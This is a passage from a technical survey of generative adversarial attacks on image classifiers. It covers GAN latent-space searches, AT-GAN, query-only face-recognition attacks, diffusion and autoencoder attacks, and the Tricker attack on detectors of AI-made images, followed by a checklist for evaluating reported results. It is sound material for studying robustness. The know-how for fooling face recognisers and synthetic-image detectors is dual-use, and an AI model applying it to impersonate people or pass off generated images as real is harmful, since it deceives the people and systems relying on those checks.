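Training the GAN doesn't involve the target classifier, so an attacker can use one GAN against any classifier for the same kind of data. With AdvGAN, the attacker has to train again for each new target unless the outputs transfer. The drawback of searching the generator's input space is that every image needs a new search, often with hundreds of gradient steps.

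If the search starts from random numbers, there is no original image, so there is no perturbation to measure and no budget to respect. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, called the results unrestricted adversarial examples and defined them as

$$\{x \in \mathcal{O} : o(x) \neq f(x)\}$$

where $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of images that look realistic to people, $o(x)$ is the label people give and $f(x)$ is the classifier's. Ordinary adversarial examples belong to this set, and so do the classifier's everyday mistakes. A classifier with 98% accuracy therefore has unrestricted adversarial examples before anyone attacks it. What the attack adds is a way to produce them on demand.

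### The search through a class-conditional GAN

Song and colleagues used an auxiliary-classifier GAN (AC-GAN), whose generator $g$ takes a latent vector $z$ and a class label. During training, a discriminator scores how realistic images are, and a classifier $c$ learns to predict the class of real and generated images. The generator learns to produce images that score as realistic and that $c$ assigns to the given label, so the label "3" produces a realistic 3.

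To attack, they choose a source class $y_s$ that people should see and a wrong label $y_t$ that the target should give. They draw a random vector $z^0$ and adjust $z$ from there by gradient descent on a loss with three terms:

$$L = L_{\text{fool}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{near}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{class}}$$

- $L_{\text{fool}} = -\log f(y_t \mid g(z, y_s))$ falls as the target becomes more confident in the wrong label.
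- $L_{\text{near}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i \max(0,\, |z_i - z^0_i| - \epsilon)$ keeps each of the $m$ latent numbers within about $\epsilon$ of its starting value. Without it, the search might end at the same image every time.
- $L_{\text{class}} = -\log c(y_s \mid g(z, y_s))$ falls as the auxiliary classifier becomes more confident in the source class, which is meant to stop a 3 from turning into an 8.

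If the search fails after a fixed number of steps, the program draws a new $z^0$ and starts again.

The $\epsilon$ in $L_{\text{near}}$ limits changes to latent numbers, not pixels, and it is a soft limit, like AdvGAN's hinge. Suppose $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\lambda_1 = 100$, and the search moves one latent number from 0.5 to 0.9. This exceeds the limit by 0.3, which in a vector of 128 numbers adds $100 \times 0.3 / 128$, or about 0.23, to the loss. If the move also raises the target's probability for the wrong label from 0.02 to 0.10, $L_{\text{fool}}$ falls by about 1.6. This is more than the penalty, so the search accepts the move.

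The search can also add small noise, $\epsilon_{\text{attack}} \tanh(\tau)$, to the generated image and optimise $\tau$ together with $z$. The tanh keeps the noise at each pixel between $-\epsilon_{\text{attack}}$ and $\epsilon_{\text{attack}}$. Song and colleagues set $\epsilon_{\text{attack}}$ to 0.3 on MNIST and to 0.03 on house numbers and faces.

They also give a reason why the search should usually leave the true label unchanged. A generator turns a short list of numbers into hundreds or thousands of pixels, and a classifier turns those pixels into a few scores. As with FGSM, small changes in many pixels can add up to a large change in a score, but each pixel depends only on the short list. A small move in latent space should therefore change the classifier's scores more than it changes the picture. This explanation is plausible but not guaranteed to hold, because their proof covers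 only random linear functions with independent weights, and trained networks are not such functions.

### The test against two certified defences

A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation within a stated size limit can change the classifier's prediction on a given image. Song and colleagues attacked two such MNIST classifiers, one by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang and one by Kolter and Wong. They made 1,000 untargeted images per digit for each classifier, without the added noise. Five Amazon Mechanical Turk workers labelled each image or answered "N/A", and the majority vote counted as the true label. On real MNIST digits, 99.6% of majority votes matched the official label.

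| Defence | Images with the intended label, all digits | Same, for the digit 1 | Highest possible success rate within 0.1 per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang | 86.6% | 48.3% | 35.0% |
| Kolter and Wong | 88.8% | 57.3% | 5.8% |

Each certificate covers only images within 0.1 per pixel of a particular dataset image, so these results don't refute the certificates. A generated 3 whose stroke runs one pixel further left than in any dataset image can differ from all of them by nearly 1.0 at that pixel, and no certificate covers it. Song and colleagues also say that the original defence isn't broken, because they consider a different threat.

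The percentages also have different denominators. The 5.8% is an upper bound on the share of dataset images that an attacker could turn into errors. The 88.8% is the share of images shown to workers that they gave the intended label, and all of these images had already fooled the classifier, because Song and colleagues' search restarts until it finds one that does. This figure would be the same if nine searches had failed for every one that succeeded, so the comparison doesn't show that the new attack is 15 times as strong as the best attack within the budget. The test does show that a proof about small changes gives no assurance about new inputs, even for digits.

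About half of the images of the digit 1 lost their label, a much worse result than for the other digits. Tsai's generated 1s had a similar weakness, perhaps because a few extra marks on a single stroke are enough to suggest another digit. Song and colleagues also set $\lambda_2$ to zero in all their MNIST attacks, so the auxiliary classifier did not help preserve the label during the search. They don't report whether using it would have improved the results for the 1s.

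An attacker could also fool certified classifiers by running PGD with a larger perturbation limit. Song and colleagues raised the limit to 0.31 for one defence and 0.2 for the other, and the attacks succeeded 86.0% and 83.5% of the time. They also showed people an adversarial image beside a real one and asked which was synthetic. For the two defences, people identified the PGD images 92.9% and 87.6% of the time, and the images from the latent search 76.8% and 78.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the searched images looked more natural than the PGD images but were still usually recognisable as synthetic.

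### Adversarially trained targets and transfer

Song and colleagues also ran targeted attacks on classifiers adversarially trained with PGD. Without added noise, workers gave the intended label to 85.2% of the images on MNIST, 84.2% on house numbers and 91.1% on faces, which were classified by gender. With noise, the figures were 85.0%, 91.6% and 86.7%, so the noise made no consistent difference.

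The noise mattered more for transfer, which was tested by giving the MNIST images that workers had approved to classifiers that the search hadn't used. A normally trained copy of the same architecture still labelled 95.1% of the noise-free images correctly, compared with 99.5% of ordinary ones. With noise, its accuracy fell to 78.3%. The largest drop was for Kolter and Wong's certified classifier, from 98.2% to 63.0%. But noise of 0.3 per pixel is as large as the maximum perturbation AdvGAN allows on MNIST, so much of this transfer may come from adding an ordinary perturbation to a generated digit. The latent search alone seems to find images that mostly fool only one network.

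### Searching around an existing image

A year earlier, Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, had searched a GAN's latent space for changes to a given input. They trained a GAN and then a second network, the inverter $I$, which maps an image back to a latent vector that approximately reproduces it. The attack looks for the nearest latent vector that changes the classifier's answer:

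$$z^* = \arg\min_{\tilde z} \|\tilde z - I(x)\| \quad \text{such that} \quad f(g(\tilde z)) \neq f(x)$$

The search draws random vectors close to $I(x)$, generates an image from each and queries the classifier, without using gradients. If no image changes the classifier's prediction, the search widens the range slightly and tries again. On images, Zhao and colleagues drew 5,000 samples at each range, so searching ten ranges would take 50,000 queries. A second version starts with a wide range and repeatedly narrows it, and was about four times as fast.

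Because the attack needs only the classifier's predictions, it also works on classifiers that have no useful gradients. Zhao and colleagues used it on two MNIST classifiers, a random forest (a collection of decision trees) with 90.45% accuracy and a small neural network with 98.71% accuracy. Fooling the neural network usually took larger changes to the digit, which they take as a sign that it is more robust.

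They applied the same idea to sentences, where adding faint noise is impossible because words are discrete. Their system converts a sentence into continuous numbers, changes those slightly and converts them back. One classifier they tested predicts whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. It correctly labeled "The man is walking his dog" as contradicting a sentence about a man grilling. When the search changed the dog sentence to "The man is walking by the dog", the classifier labeled it as following from the grilling sentence.

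Their photographs show a weakness in the definition, which requires the classifier's output to change but not the true label to stay the same. They attacked a classifier that separates churches from towers. To change its output from "church" to "tower", the search sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings and in one case turned a tree into a tower. A classifier may be right to label a picture "tower" when a tower has been added to it. This classifier was also only 71.3% accurate with two classes, so finding inputs that it mislabels was not difficult.

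### Training the generator to skip the search

Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AT-GAN*, combined the two ways of using a GAN. They first train an ordinary class-conditional GAN. Then they copy its generator and train the copy to attack, with the loss

$$L = \alpha\, \mathcal{H}(f(g_{\text{attack}}(z, y)),\, y_t) + \beta\, \|g_{\text{original}}(z, y) + \rho - g_{\text{attack}}(z, y)\|_2$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the cross-entropy for the wrong label $y_t$ and $\rho$ is a little random noise. The copy has to fool the target while producing almost the same image as the frozen original does from the same latent vector. Afterwards, each random vector gives an adversarial example in one forward pass. Making 1,000 of them for an MNIST classifier took 0.2 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds for PGD and at least two and a half minutes for Song and colleagues' search. The times leave out both stages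 of training.

The table shows success rates against four MNIST classifiers that had undergone adversarial training with PGD. The PGD attack had a budget of 0.3.

| Target | PGD | Latent search | AT-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5.9% | 84.6% | 91.4% |
| Model B | 36.2% | 80.7% | 95.6% |
| Model C | 9.6% | 87.8% | 90.0% |
| Model D | 81.1% | 44.5% | 99.7% |

AT-GAN led less consistently on Fashion-MNIST. Against a version of model C given a simpler kind of adversarial training, AT-GAN reached 88.9%, while the latent search reached 95.6%.

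Wang and colleagues call their examples "non-constrained", but the second term of their loss is a distance penalty much like Baluja and Fischer's, measured from a generated image instead of a real one. They argue that a small enough distance keeps the images as realistic and varied as real data. But as the distance shrinks, the method gets closer to an ordinary perturbation attack on generated images. They report no limit on the final distance. They also criticise the latent search for needing human evaluation, but AT-GAN needs it too. They judge realism from sample images and don't report asking people to label them, so an image that has become another digit would count as a success in the table.

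### Searching with queries alone

A frozen GAN can also help an attacker who sees nothing but the target's top label. Na, Ji and Kim (2022), in *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries*, adapted an existing query attack, HopSkipJump, to the latent space of StyleGAN2, a GAN that produces detailed faces. They call the result Latent-HSJA. To make a face recogniser identify a photograph of person A as person B, it proceeds as follows:

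1. An encoder network converts one photograph of each person into a latent vector.
2. The search starts from B's vector, whose image the recogniser already labels as B.
3. It moves towards A's vector as far as the label allows. It finds the boundary by repeated halving and estimates from further queries which direction along the boundary leads closer to A.
4. It stops when it runs out of queries and keeps the image closest to A that the recogniser still labels as B.

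The success rate is always 100% because the search never leaves the region labelled B, so the important measure is how closely the final image resembles A. Na and colleagues tested a recogniser with 307 identities and compared their method with the original HopSkipJump, which changes pixels. They measured resemblance with a face-similarity score, where higher is better, and a perceptual distance called LPIPS, where lower is better.

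| Queries | Similarity, pixel search | Similarity, latent search | LPIPS, pixel search | LPIPS, latent search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.569 | 0.719 | 0.287 | 0.119 |
| 5,000 | 0.728 | 0.797 | 0.132 | 0.061 |
| 10,000 | 0.821 | 0.811 | 0.067 | 0.053 |
| 20,000 | 0.895 | 0.819 | 0.029 | 0.049 |

The latent search is clearly better up to 5,000 queries. An early result from the pixel search looks like B with visible noise, while the GAN always produces a clean face. Later the latent search almost stops improving and the pixel search overtakes it. Na and colleagues suggest starting in latent space and finishing with pixels. The table somewhat overstates the latent search's performance, because they compared its result with StyleGAN2's reconstruction of A instead of the actual photograph, so the scores leave out any error made by the encoder.

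With permission, they also attacked Clarifai's commercial celebrity recogniser, which can identify more than 10,000 people. The average similarity over five pairs was 0.694 after about 20,000 queries. At the price they quote, $0.001 per query, each image would cost about $20. The test shows that the attack can run against a real service, but five pairs are too few to estimate its quality reliably.

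The attacker may not need a photograph of B. Na and colleagues generated random faces with a GAN trained on the face collection that the recogniser's data came from, and recorded which identity the recogniser assigned to each face. After 5,000 queries, the recogniser had assigned at least one face to 301 of the 307 identities, and after 40,000, to all of them. The researchers point out that these faces are only starting points, since a random face labelled as B may look like B.

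### Why people have to check the label

A latent search lacks the assurance a small pixel budget gives that the true label hasn't changed. It can redraw a 3 in another handwriting or as an 8, and both count as successes if the program checks only the target's answer. The problem is worse for faces. Latent-HSJA starts from B and stops partway to A, so the final face may have features of both, and it isn't obvious whom people would say it shows. Na and colleagues acknowledge that the image is sometimes unusable even when the two latent vectors are close, and their evidence consists of automatic scores.

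Human labelling still leaves some doubt. In Song and colleagues' labelling study, all five workers agreed on only about half of the images, with some variation between datasets. In a majority vote, a label chosen by three of the five workers counts the same as one chosen by all five.

Studies also differ in what they ask participants. Song and colleagues asked mainly what an image shows. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a framework for human studies of unrestricted attacks, sets a stricter condition: people must give the altered image the same label as the original, and their average rating of how modified it looks must stay within a small tolerance of the rating for real images. This definition requires an original image, so it excludes images that a GAN generates from scratch.

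Fazlija and colleagues tested three attacks that change colours and three that use diffusion models, collecting more than 34,000 ratings from 346 participants. All six attacks failed the imperceptibility condition, which undermines claims that such images go unnoticed. The images may still have kept their labels, since people can notice that a dog is an odd colour and still call it a dog. The language model GPT-4o consistently flagged images from only four of the six attacks, so it could serve as a first screen but not replace the participants.

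### Diffusion models and autoencoders take over

Recent attacks of this kind mostly use diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image by removing a little of the noise at each of many steps. The attacker can intervene at every step, whereas a GAN generates an image in one pass and the attacker can steer it only through the input. Each step in *ScoreAdv* (2025) produces a slightly cleaner image, shifts it along the target's gradient towards the chosen wrong label, and then blends it with a reference image. *VENOM* (2025) uses text to direct the generation.

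Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, skip the diffusion process and use only the autoencoder that comes with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. Its encoder compresses a photograph into a latent code and its decoder turns the code back into a picture. Their attack, LTA, changes the code $z$ to minimise

$$-\mathbb{E}_t\left[\text{CE}(f(t(\text{Dec}(z))),\, y)\right] + \lambda\, \text{mean}_i \max(|\text{Dec}(z)_i - x_i| - \epsilon,\, 0)$$

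where $f$ is a surrogate, $y$ is the correct label and $t$ is a random resizing and cropping of the picture. The second term is a soft pixel budget, set to 16/255. LTA takes 150 steps per image and blurs the change to the code slightly after every tenth.

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, LTA had an average success rate of 89.9% on 1,000 photographs and nine classifiers, including the surrogate. The best of seven other recent attacks reached 83.4%. LTA's lead was largest on four transformer targets, where it reached 86.5% against 72.8%. Shaar and colleagues attribute this to the decoder, which turns small changes in the code into smooth, broad changes in the image. Such changes depend less on one network's peculiarities than fine noise does, and they are harder to remove by purification. After a diffusion model had cleaned the images, LTA still succeeded on 63.9%, compared with 35.5% for the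 next best attack.

However, LTA's changes were larger than its stated budget allows. Changing every pixel value by 16 levels, the most allowed, would give a signal-to-noise ratio of 24.05 decibels on the measure that Shaar and colleagues report, so no image within the budget could score lower. LTA averaged 22.26 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 20 levels. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, it reached its best average success rate, 98.4%, and its worst ratio, 18.75 decibels, or about 29 levels. All seven other attacks except DiffAttack, which uses a diffusion model, averaged above 24.05 decibels. Setting the budget anywhere from 4/255 to 32/255 hardly affected LTA's success, which also suggests that the penalty does little. Some of LTA's lead must come from its larger changes, but the published comparison isn't enough to determine how much.

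People noticed the changes too. Eight participants viewed single images and judged whether each was original or modified. They judged 91.5% of untouched photographs to be original, compared with 57.0% of DiffAttack's images and 19.0% of LTA's. LTA's rate was about the same as that of a gradient attack on pixels. The participants did not say what the images showed, so the study did not check whether the labels were still correct.

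These models cover far more subjects than GANs do. The GAN attacks above worked on digits, clothes, faces and two kinds of building, and each needed a GAN for that kind of data. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder handles everyday photographs, is already trained and has its own encoder, so the attacker doesn't need to build an inverter. But unlike an AC-GAN, it doesn't take a class label as input, and the weak pixel penalty is the only term in LTA's loss that helps keep the picture in its class.

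The newer methods are also slow. LTA took 38 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor and DiffAttack took 68, while a simple gradient attack took about half a second. At that rate, a tester using LTA would need more than ten hours to produce a thousand examples. Song and colleagues' search took roughly 0.15 seconds per MNIST digit in Wang and colleagues' test, though those images are tiny.

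## Checking that a reported success is real

Papers on generator attacks report at least three percentages, and the same attack can score differently on each. The success rate of an untargeted attack counts every wrong label, while the fooling ratio, or fooling rate, counts every label that the attack changes. Accuracy under attack is the share of attacked images that the classifier still gets right, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

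Poursaeed and colleagues report both the fooling ratio, which is the share of predictions changed, and the accuracy under attack for GAP. With a limit of 10 levels, their per-image generator changed 80.8% of VGG-16's predictions and reduced its accuracy to 17.7%. VGG-16 was therefore wrong on 82.3% of the images, slightly more than the fooling ratio. Some images it had already mislabelled kept the same wrong label, so they count as errors but not as changed predictions.

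Mistaking a classifier's accuracy for an attack's success rate can make a low success rate look high. Xiao and colleagues write that AdvGAN came first in a public black-box challenge with "92.76% accuracy". This is the accuracy of the defended classifier, which got only 7.24% of the attacked digits wrong, including any it would have got wrong without the attack.

### Allowing for ordinary errors

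The success formula in Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark counts every wrong answer on an attacked image as a success. This is harmless if the tester attacks only images that the classifier first labelled correctly. Otherwise, an attack that does nothing will have a success rate equal to the classifier's ordinary error rate.

As an illustration, suppose a classifier mislabels 20 of 100 clean images and 30 of the same images under attack. If the 20 that were already wrong stay wrong, the attack has spoiled 10 of the 80 that were right. The corrected success rate is 12.5%, not 30%:

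$$\frac{e_{\text{attack}} - e_{\text{clean}}}{1 - e_{\text{clean}}} = \frac{0.30 - 0.20}{1 - 0.20} = 0.125$$

where $e$ is the error rate. The same test gives four quite different figures:

| Measure | Value in the illustration |
|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | 70% |
| Success rate, uncorrected | 30% |
| Fooling ratio | 10% to 30%, depending on how many of the 20 switch to another wrong label |
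| Success rate, corrected | 12.5% |

The assumption about the 20 images can be wrong. If the attack corrected 5 of them, it must have caused the model to misclassify 15 of the other 80 to reach 30 errors, and the true rate would be 18.75%. The formula therefore gives the lowest rate that fits the two totals. It is mainly useful for reading papers that report only totals, since a tester who has the prediction for each image can count the successes directly.

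When errors go uncorrected, very different attacks often score about the same against a network, as many do against the adversarially trained network in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. For a targeted attack, the tester should leave out images that belong to the target class and measure how often the classifier gives that label without an attack.

### The checks in order

1. Run the target on the unaltered images. An accuracy below the published figure points to wrong preprocessing or the wrong weights. Wang and colleagues recommend the updated ResNet weights in torchvision, a widely used software library, because stronger data augmentation has made these networks more robust. An attack that depends on the older weights will do worse after the switch. The "DEFAULT" setting they suggest can load different weights in a later version of the library, so the tester should also record which weights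 it loaded.

2. Save the adversarial examples as image files, reload them and test those. If the attack relies on changes that rounding to 8 bits removes, its success drops after reloading. Wang and colleagues found several studies that skip this step, and they accept PNG or JPG files. PNG keeps the rounded values exactly. JPG compression usually changes them again, which makes it a harder test.

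3. Measure the perturbation on the reloaded files, after all scaling and clipping, and report the largest value over all images. An average can hide images that exceed the limit, and rounding alone can cause an excess. A limit of 0.01 is 2.55 levels, so a full-sized change rounds to 3 levels, or about 0.012. The measurement also has to use the output function from the test. *GENADA* multiplies the budget by the tanh of the generator's raw output during training, but by its sign during testing. A raw output of 0.1 therefore uses a tenth of the budget in training and all of it in the test.

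4. Use images that neither the target nor the generator trained on. A generator that has merely fitted its training images will succeed much more often on those than on new ones. A tester who uses held-out images to decide when to stop training needs a further set for the final result. Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2017), in *NAG*, trained a generator of universal perturbations this way, with 1,000 held-out images for stopping and the 50,000 ImageNet validation images for the final test.

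5. Replace the perturbation with random noise of the same size. If the noise does nearly as well, the budget is too generous or the classifier is fragile, and the generator deserves little credit. The checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which is meant for testing defences, suggests at least 10,000 noise patterns per image. A generator usually gets one attempt per image, so one noise pattern per image is the fairer comparison here.

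6. Repeat the attack with larger budgets. Success should keep rising, and a curve that dips or levels off early usually means a fault in the attack. At an L-infinity budget of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guess. If the generator still fails there, the classifier's robustness can't be the reason.

7. Run a strong per-image attack on the same images, with the same budget and goal. This shows whether a low success rate comes from a robust classifier or a weak generator. If the per-image attack succeeds far more often, the generator is the problem.

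8. Ask people to label a sample without telling them the intended answer, and mix in unaltered images to see how often they make mistakes anyway. The fault is an image that has really changed class, and it shows when people agree with the classifier. In *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation* (2023), which uses a diffusion model, people correctly labelled 94% of altered photographs but only 70% of the invented images that had fooled the classifier. If an attack of the second kind had a reported success rate of 90%, only about 63% of its images would be true adversarial examples.

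9. State the computing cost. Wang and colleagues ask for this because many recent attacks improve transfer by computing gradients on many copies of each image. For a generator, the cost most likely to be missing is training. A paper that gives only the time per image has left it out.

Automatic measures of image quality can't replace the eighth check. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) avoids using two common ones, the Fréchet inception distance and the inception score, as main measures, partly because both rely on simple vision networks that the adversarial examples might also fool.

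### Making the per-image baseline strong enough

A generator can look good only because it is compared with a weak attack. *GENADA* lists FGSM among its "strong white-box baselines", but *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* notes that FGSM was not designed as a strong test and advises against using it alone. *GENADA* also includes the iterative version of FGSM, a much better baseline because it is nearly the same as PGD without the random start.

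The baseline can also contain mistakes. Carlini (2019) found in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning* that a platform for comparing attacks and defences had implemented attacks incorrectly and greatly underestimated their strength. Two tests from the 2019 checklist catch many such errors. An iterative attack should beat a single-step attack, and doubling the number of steps should not raise its success further. If a generator beats a white-box attack that has passed both tests, the baseline is still suspect, because a per-image search could in principle find any perturbation that the generator outputs within the same budget.

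Small design choices affect the results of even strong attacks. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), the paper behind AutoAttack, compares untargeted and targeted versions of one PGD-like attack. On ten defended CIFAR-10 classifiers, the targeted version lowered measured accuracy by 1.1 to 5.8 points more than the untargeted version did. A generator could therefore beat the untargeted version by a few points and still do worse than the targeted one.

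For this reason the tester should run several attacks and count an image as fooled if any of them fools it. Suppose one attack fools images 1 to 5 out of ten, and another fools images 4 to 8. Each succeeds on 50% of the images, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on 80%. Carlini criticised the same platform for averaging over attacks, which would give 50% here.

Wang and colleagues recommend comparing attacks mainly within a category, such as generators with other generators, because attacks from different categories can be combined and comparisons between them can be misleading. This is sensible for ranking new generator designs, but not for testing a classifier, where the tester needs to know the worst that any attack can do.

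### Training faults and their signs

If a generator is supposed to respond to each image, producing nearly the same pattern for all of them is mode collapse. The per-image generator that Poursaeed and colleagues trained in GAP partly did this, converging to simple patterns that worked on most images but still contained features of the input. When they trained a generator to make a universal perturbation under an L2 limit, it settled on one bird-like pattern for all images. This wasn't a fault, because they wanted a single pattern, and they think this was the one that fools VGG-16 on the most images.

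A generator that has collapsed to nearly the same perturbation for every image can still have a high success rate, because one good pattern can fool a classifier on most images. A better test is to add each image's perturbation to a different image. If the success rate hardly falls, the generator is largely ignoring its input.

*An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models* (2021) describes a generator that wrote replies meant to fool a classifier that separates human replies from machine ones. The generator found a pattern that fooled the classifier in most conversations but had little to do with what the other speaker had said. The researchers added a second classifier, which recognises replies picked at random, and took the geometric mean of the two scores. A reply with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 gets only 0.3, so the generator can't get a high score with a reply that ignores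 the conversation.

For images, the evidence is more about preventing generator collapse. Mopuri and colleagues feared that a fooling loss alone would produce only a few patterns, so they added a diversity loss that pushes the classifier's outputs for different perturbations apart. They measured variety by counting the labels that make up 95% of the classifier's predictions under attack. On ResNet-50, raising the weight of the diversity loss from 0.1 to 10 increased the count from 253 to 348 but cut the fooling rate from 89.0% to 76.3%. They report no run with a weight of zero, so it isn't clear that the generator would have collapsed without the diversity loss. *Ask, Acquire, and Attack* (2018) uses a similar loss for the same reason.

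A higher success rate on training images than on held-out images is a sign that the attack has overfitted, and the usual remedy is to train on more images. When Mopuri and colleagues trained on 1,000 images, their perturbations fooled ResNet-152 on 61.5% of the validation images. The rate was 87.2% with 10,000 training images and 91.2% with 50,000. They don't report the rates on the training images, so the size of the gap is unknown.

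**If the discriminator is too strong for the generator**, its output stays near 1 for real images and near 0 for altered ones, and with AdvGAN's squared loss the generator's GAN loss stays near 0.5. Attack success can still be high, because the fooling loss keeps training the generator, but the discriminator may no longer be making the images more realistic. Updating the discriminator less often or lowering its learning rate may restore the balance. Another option is to remove it, and Merrigan and Smeaton's face attack trained more steadily without one. Mode collapse can happen even with a balanced discriminator. *A Novel Framework for Selection of GANs for an Application* (2020) explains that the discriminator assesses each sample separately, so nothing rewards the generator for variety.

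A fooling loss that uses a margin has stalled only if its curve flattens well above zero, since a flat curve at zero means success. To find the cause of a stall, the tester can train on a single batch with the fooling loss alone and no limit on perturbation size. A working program should soon fool the target on the whole batch. If it doesn't, the likely causes are a blocked gradient or a wrong sign in the loss. If it does, the tester can restore the size limit and then the discriminator, and see which one brings the stall back.

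Running PGD at the intended budget also helps explain why a generator stalls. If PGD succeeds, the problem is in the generator or its training. If PGD fails too, the budget may be too small, or the target may have masked gradients, which give an attack no useful direction even though adversarial examples still exist.

An attack can fool the surrogate it was trained against but work much less well on the target. You can't see this in the training record, because every fooling loss in it comes from the surrogate. Poursaeed and colleagues trained a universal perturbation against ResNet-152 that changed 79.5% of that network's predictions but only 31.9% of VGG-16's. An attacker who can't query the target can get some warning by keeping one available model out of training and testing the attack on it.

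Training against several surrogates helps more when they differ. Poursaeed and colleagues trained against VGG-16 and VGG-19 together and changed 54.1% of ResNet-152's predictions, barely more than the 52.2% they got from VGG-16 alone. Mopuri and colleagues used four networks from three design families and averaged 76.4% on three networks left out of training, compared with 71.3% for the best single surrogate.

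## Comparison with gradient-based attacks

A generator can at best match a perfect per-image attack on the model it was trained against. Its advantage is speed, but in one recent study it had to attack between about 600 and 8,000 images before the time saved exceeded the training time. In the same study, the generator's images were less likely than those from gradient attacks to remain adversarial after compression and resizing. The best generators' images transfer to other models better than those from many gradient attacks, but worse than those from the strongest recent ones.

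### Strength on the attacked model

Suppose that a generator and a per-image attack have the same target, budget and goal. Let $L_x(\delta)$ be the target's loss on image $x$ after the attacker adds the perturbation $\delta$. *GENADA* sets two objectives side by side: the generator maximises the average of $L_x(G(x))$ over the data, while a per-image attack maximises $L_x(\delta)$ separately for each image. Three steps show which can go higher:

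1. For any one image, $G(x)$ is one of the perturbations within the budget, so its loss can't exceed the largest loss that any of those perturbations reaches.
2. This holds for every image, so it also holds for the average over all images.
3. It holds for every generator, including the best one.

$$\max_G \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[L_x(G(x))\right] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L_x(\delta)\right]$$

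The argument also covers success rates if $L_x$ is 1 when the target is fooled and 0 when it isn't. For example, suppose that pattern P fools the target on images 1 and 2, and pattern Q fools it on images 2 and 3. A generator too simple to tell the images apart outputs the same pattern for all three, so it succeeds on two at most. A per-image search succeeds on all three, as would a generator that learned to output P for images 1 and 2 and Q for image 3.

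The two sides are equal only if the generator can output a best perturbation for almost every image. *GENADA* gives a theorem in which the gap depends on how closely the generator can approximate those perturbations and on the remaining optimisation error. The gap can be larger on new images, because a rule learned from the training images may not fit them as well.

*GENADA* also describes a generator that runs several times on its own output. With $T$ steps, each step changes a value by at most $\epsilon/T$, so the total change is at most $\epsilon$. The generator can refine its output this way, but doing so requires $T$ forward passes, and it still gets no information about how the target responded.

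The right-hand side of the inequality describes a perfect search, which nobody can carry out on a deep network. A generator outperforms real per-image attacks whenever it comes closer to that search than they do. Xiao and colleagues report such a case on a public MNIST model that had undergone adversarial training. The model's accuracy was 93.66% under PGD, 91.69% under an optimisation attack and 88.93% under AdvGAN. If all three attacks obeyed the same perturbation limit, then for at least 4.7% of the images AdvGAN found a working perturbation and PGD did not. Longer PGD runs or more restarts might have succeeded on those images.

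Awad, Elhady and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks*. They attacked four detectors of AI-made images (D3, GramNet, RINE and SPAI), using images from five models ranging from BigGAN, a large GAN, to Stable Diffusion 3.5. For each of the 20 pairs of detector and image model, they trained a separate attack generator, called Tricker, on 4,000 AI-made images and tested it on 2,000 others. An attack succeeds when the detector labels an AI-made image as real.

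The comparison uses recall, the share of AI-made images that a detector still catches, so lower recall means a stronger attack. Without an attack, recall averaged 90.36% across the four detectors. Tricker reduced it to 0.71%, which falls between two recent gradient attacks, MIG at 1.56% and MuMoDIG at 0.35%. MIG replaces the ordinary gradient with an average of gradients along a path leading to the image, and MuMoDIG refines the choice of path. PGD reduced average recall to 2.9%. It reduced recall to zero on every detector except RINE, where the average works out at about 12%.

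These figures don't test the inequality, because the attacks had different limits. The three gradient attacks could change each value by at most 16 levels out of 255. Tricker rebuilds the whole image under a soft penalty, and with the settings that Awad and colleagues used, its loss amounts to

$$L = -2\log p_{\text{real}} + 5\,\text{RMSE}$$

where $p_{\text{real}}$ is the detector's probability that the image is real and RMSE is the root-mean-square change, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Increasing the RMSE by one brightness level adds about 0.02 to the loss. The generator recovers that by raising $p_{\text{real}}$ from 50% to 50.5%, so the penalty restrains it only lightly. When Awad and colleagues made the penalty heavier in a test on RINE, the success rate levelled off at around 82%, whereas with a light penalty it had reached nearly 99% by the third pass over the data.

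Tricker's changes had an average RMSE of 5.74 levels, the same as MuMoDIG's and smaller than MIG's 7.23. But they can exceed 16 levels in places, and Tricker's worst images contain ring-like patterns and over-bright patches, while the gradient attacks' worst images have noise across the whole picture. Awad and colleagues describe the white-box results as validation performance and used validation data to decide when to stop training, so Tricker's white-box figure may be slightly optimistic.

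### Training time and the break-even point

The run times in the AdvGAN paper leave out training, and Xiao and colleagues don't report how long it took. This matters a lot in the comparison with FGSM, which takes only 0.06 seconds for 1,000 images, so the generator saves at most 0.00006 seconds per image. If training took an hour, an attacker would have to generate at least 60 million images to save that much time. Compared with the full optimisation, which takes more than 10.8 seconds per image, the generator would save an hour after about 330 images.

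Awad and colleagues calculate this break-even point from measured times. The number of images at which a generator becomes the faster choice is

$$N = \left\lceil \frac{T_{\text{train}}}{t_{\text{gradient}} - t_{\text{generator}}} \right\rceil$$

where $T_{\text{train}}$ is the training time, the two $t$'s are the times per image, and the brackets mean rounding up. Against D3, Tricker trained for an average of 32.8 passes over the data at 292 seconds each, or 9,578 seconds. MIG takes 15.78 seconds per image and Tricker 0.0132, so each image saves 15.77 seconds. Dividing 9,578 by 15.77 gives just over 607, so the break-even point is 608 images.

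| Detector | Tricker's training time | MIG, per image | Break-even with MIG | MuMoDIG, per image | Break-even with MuMoDIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
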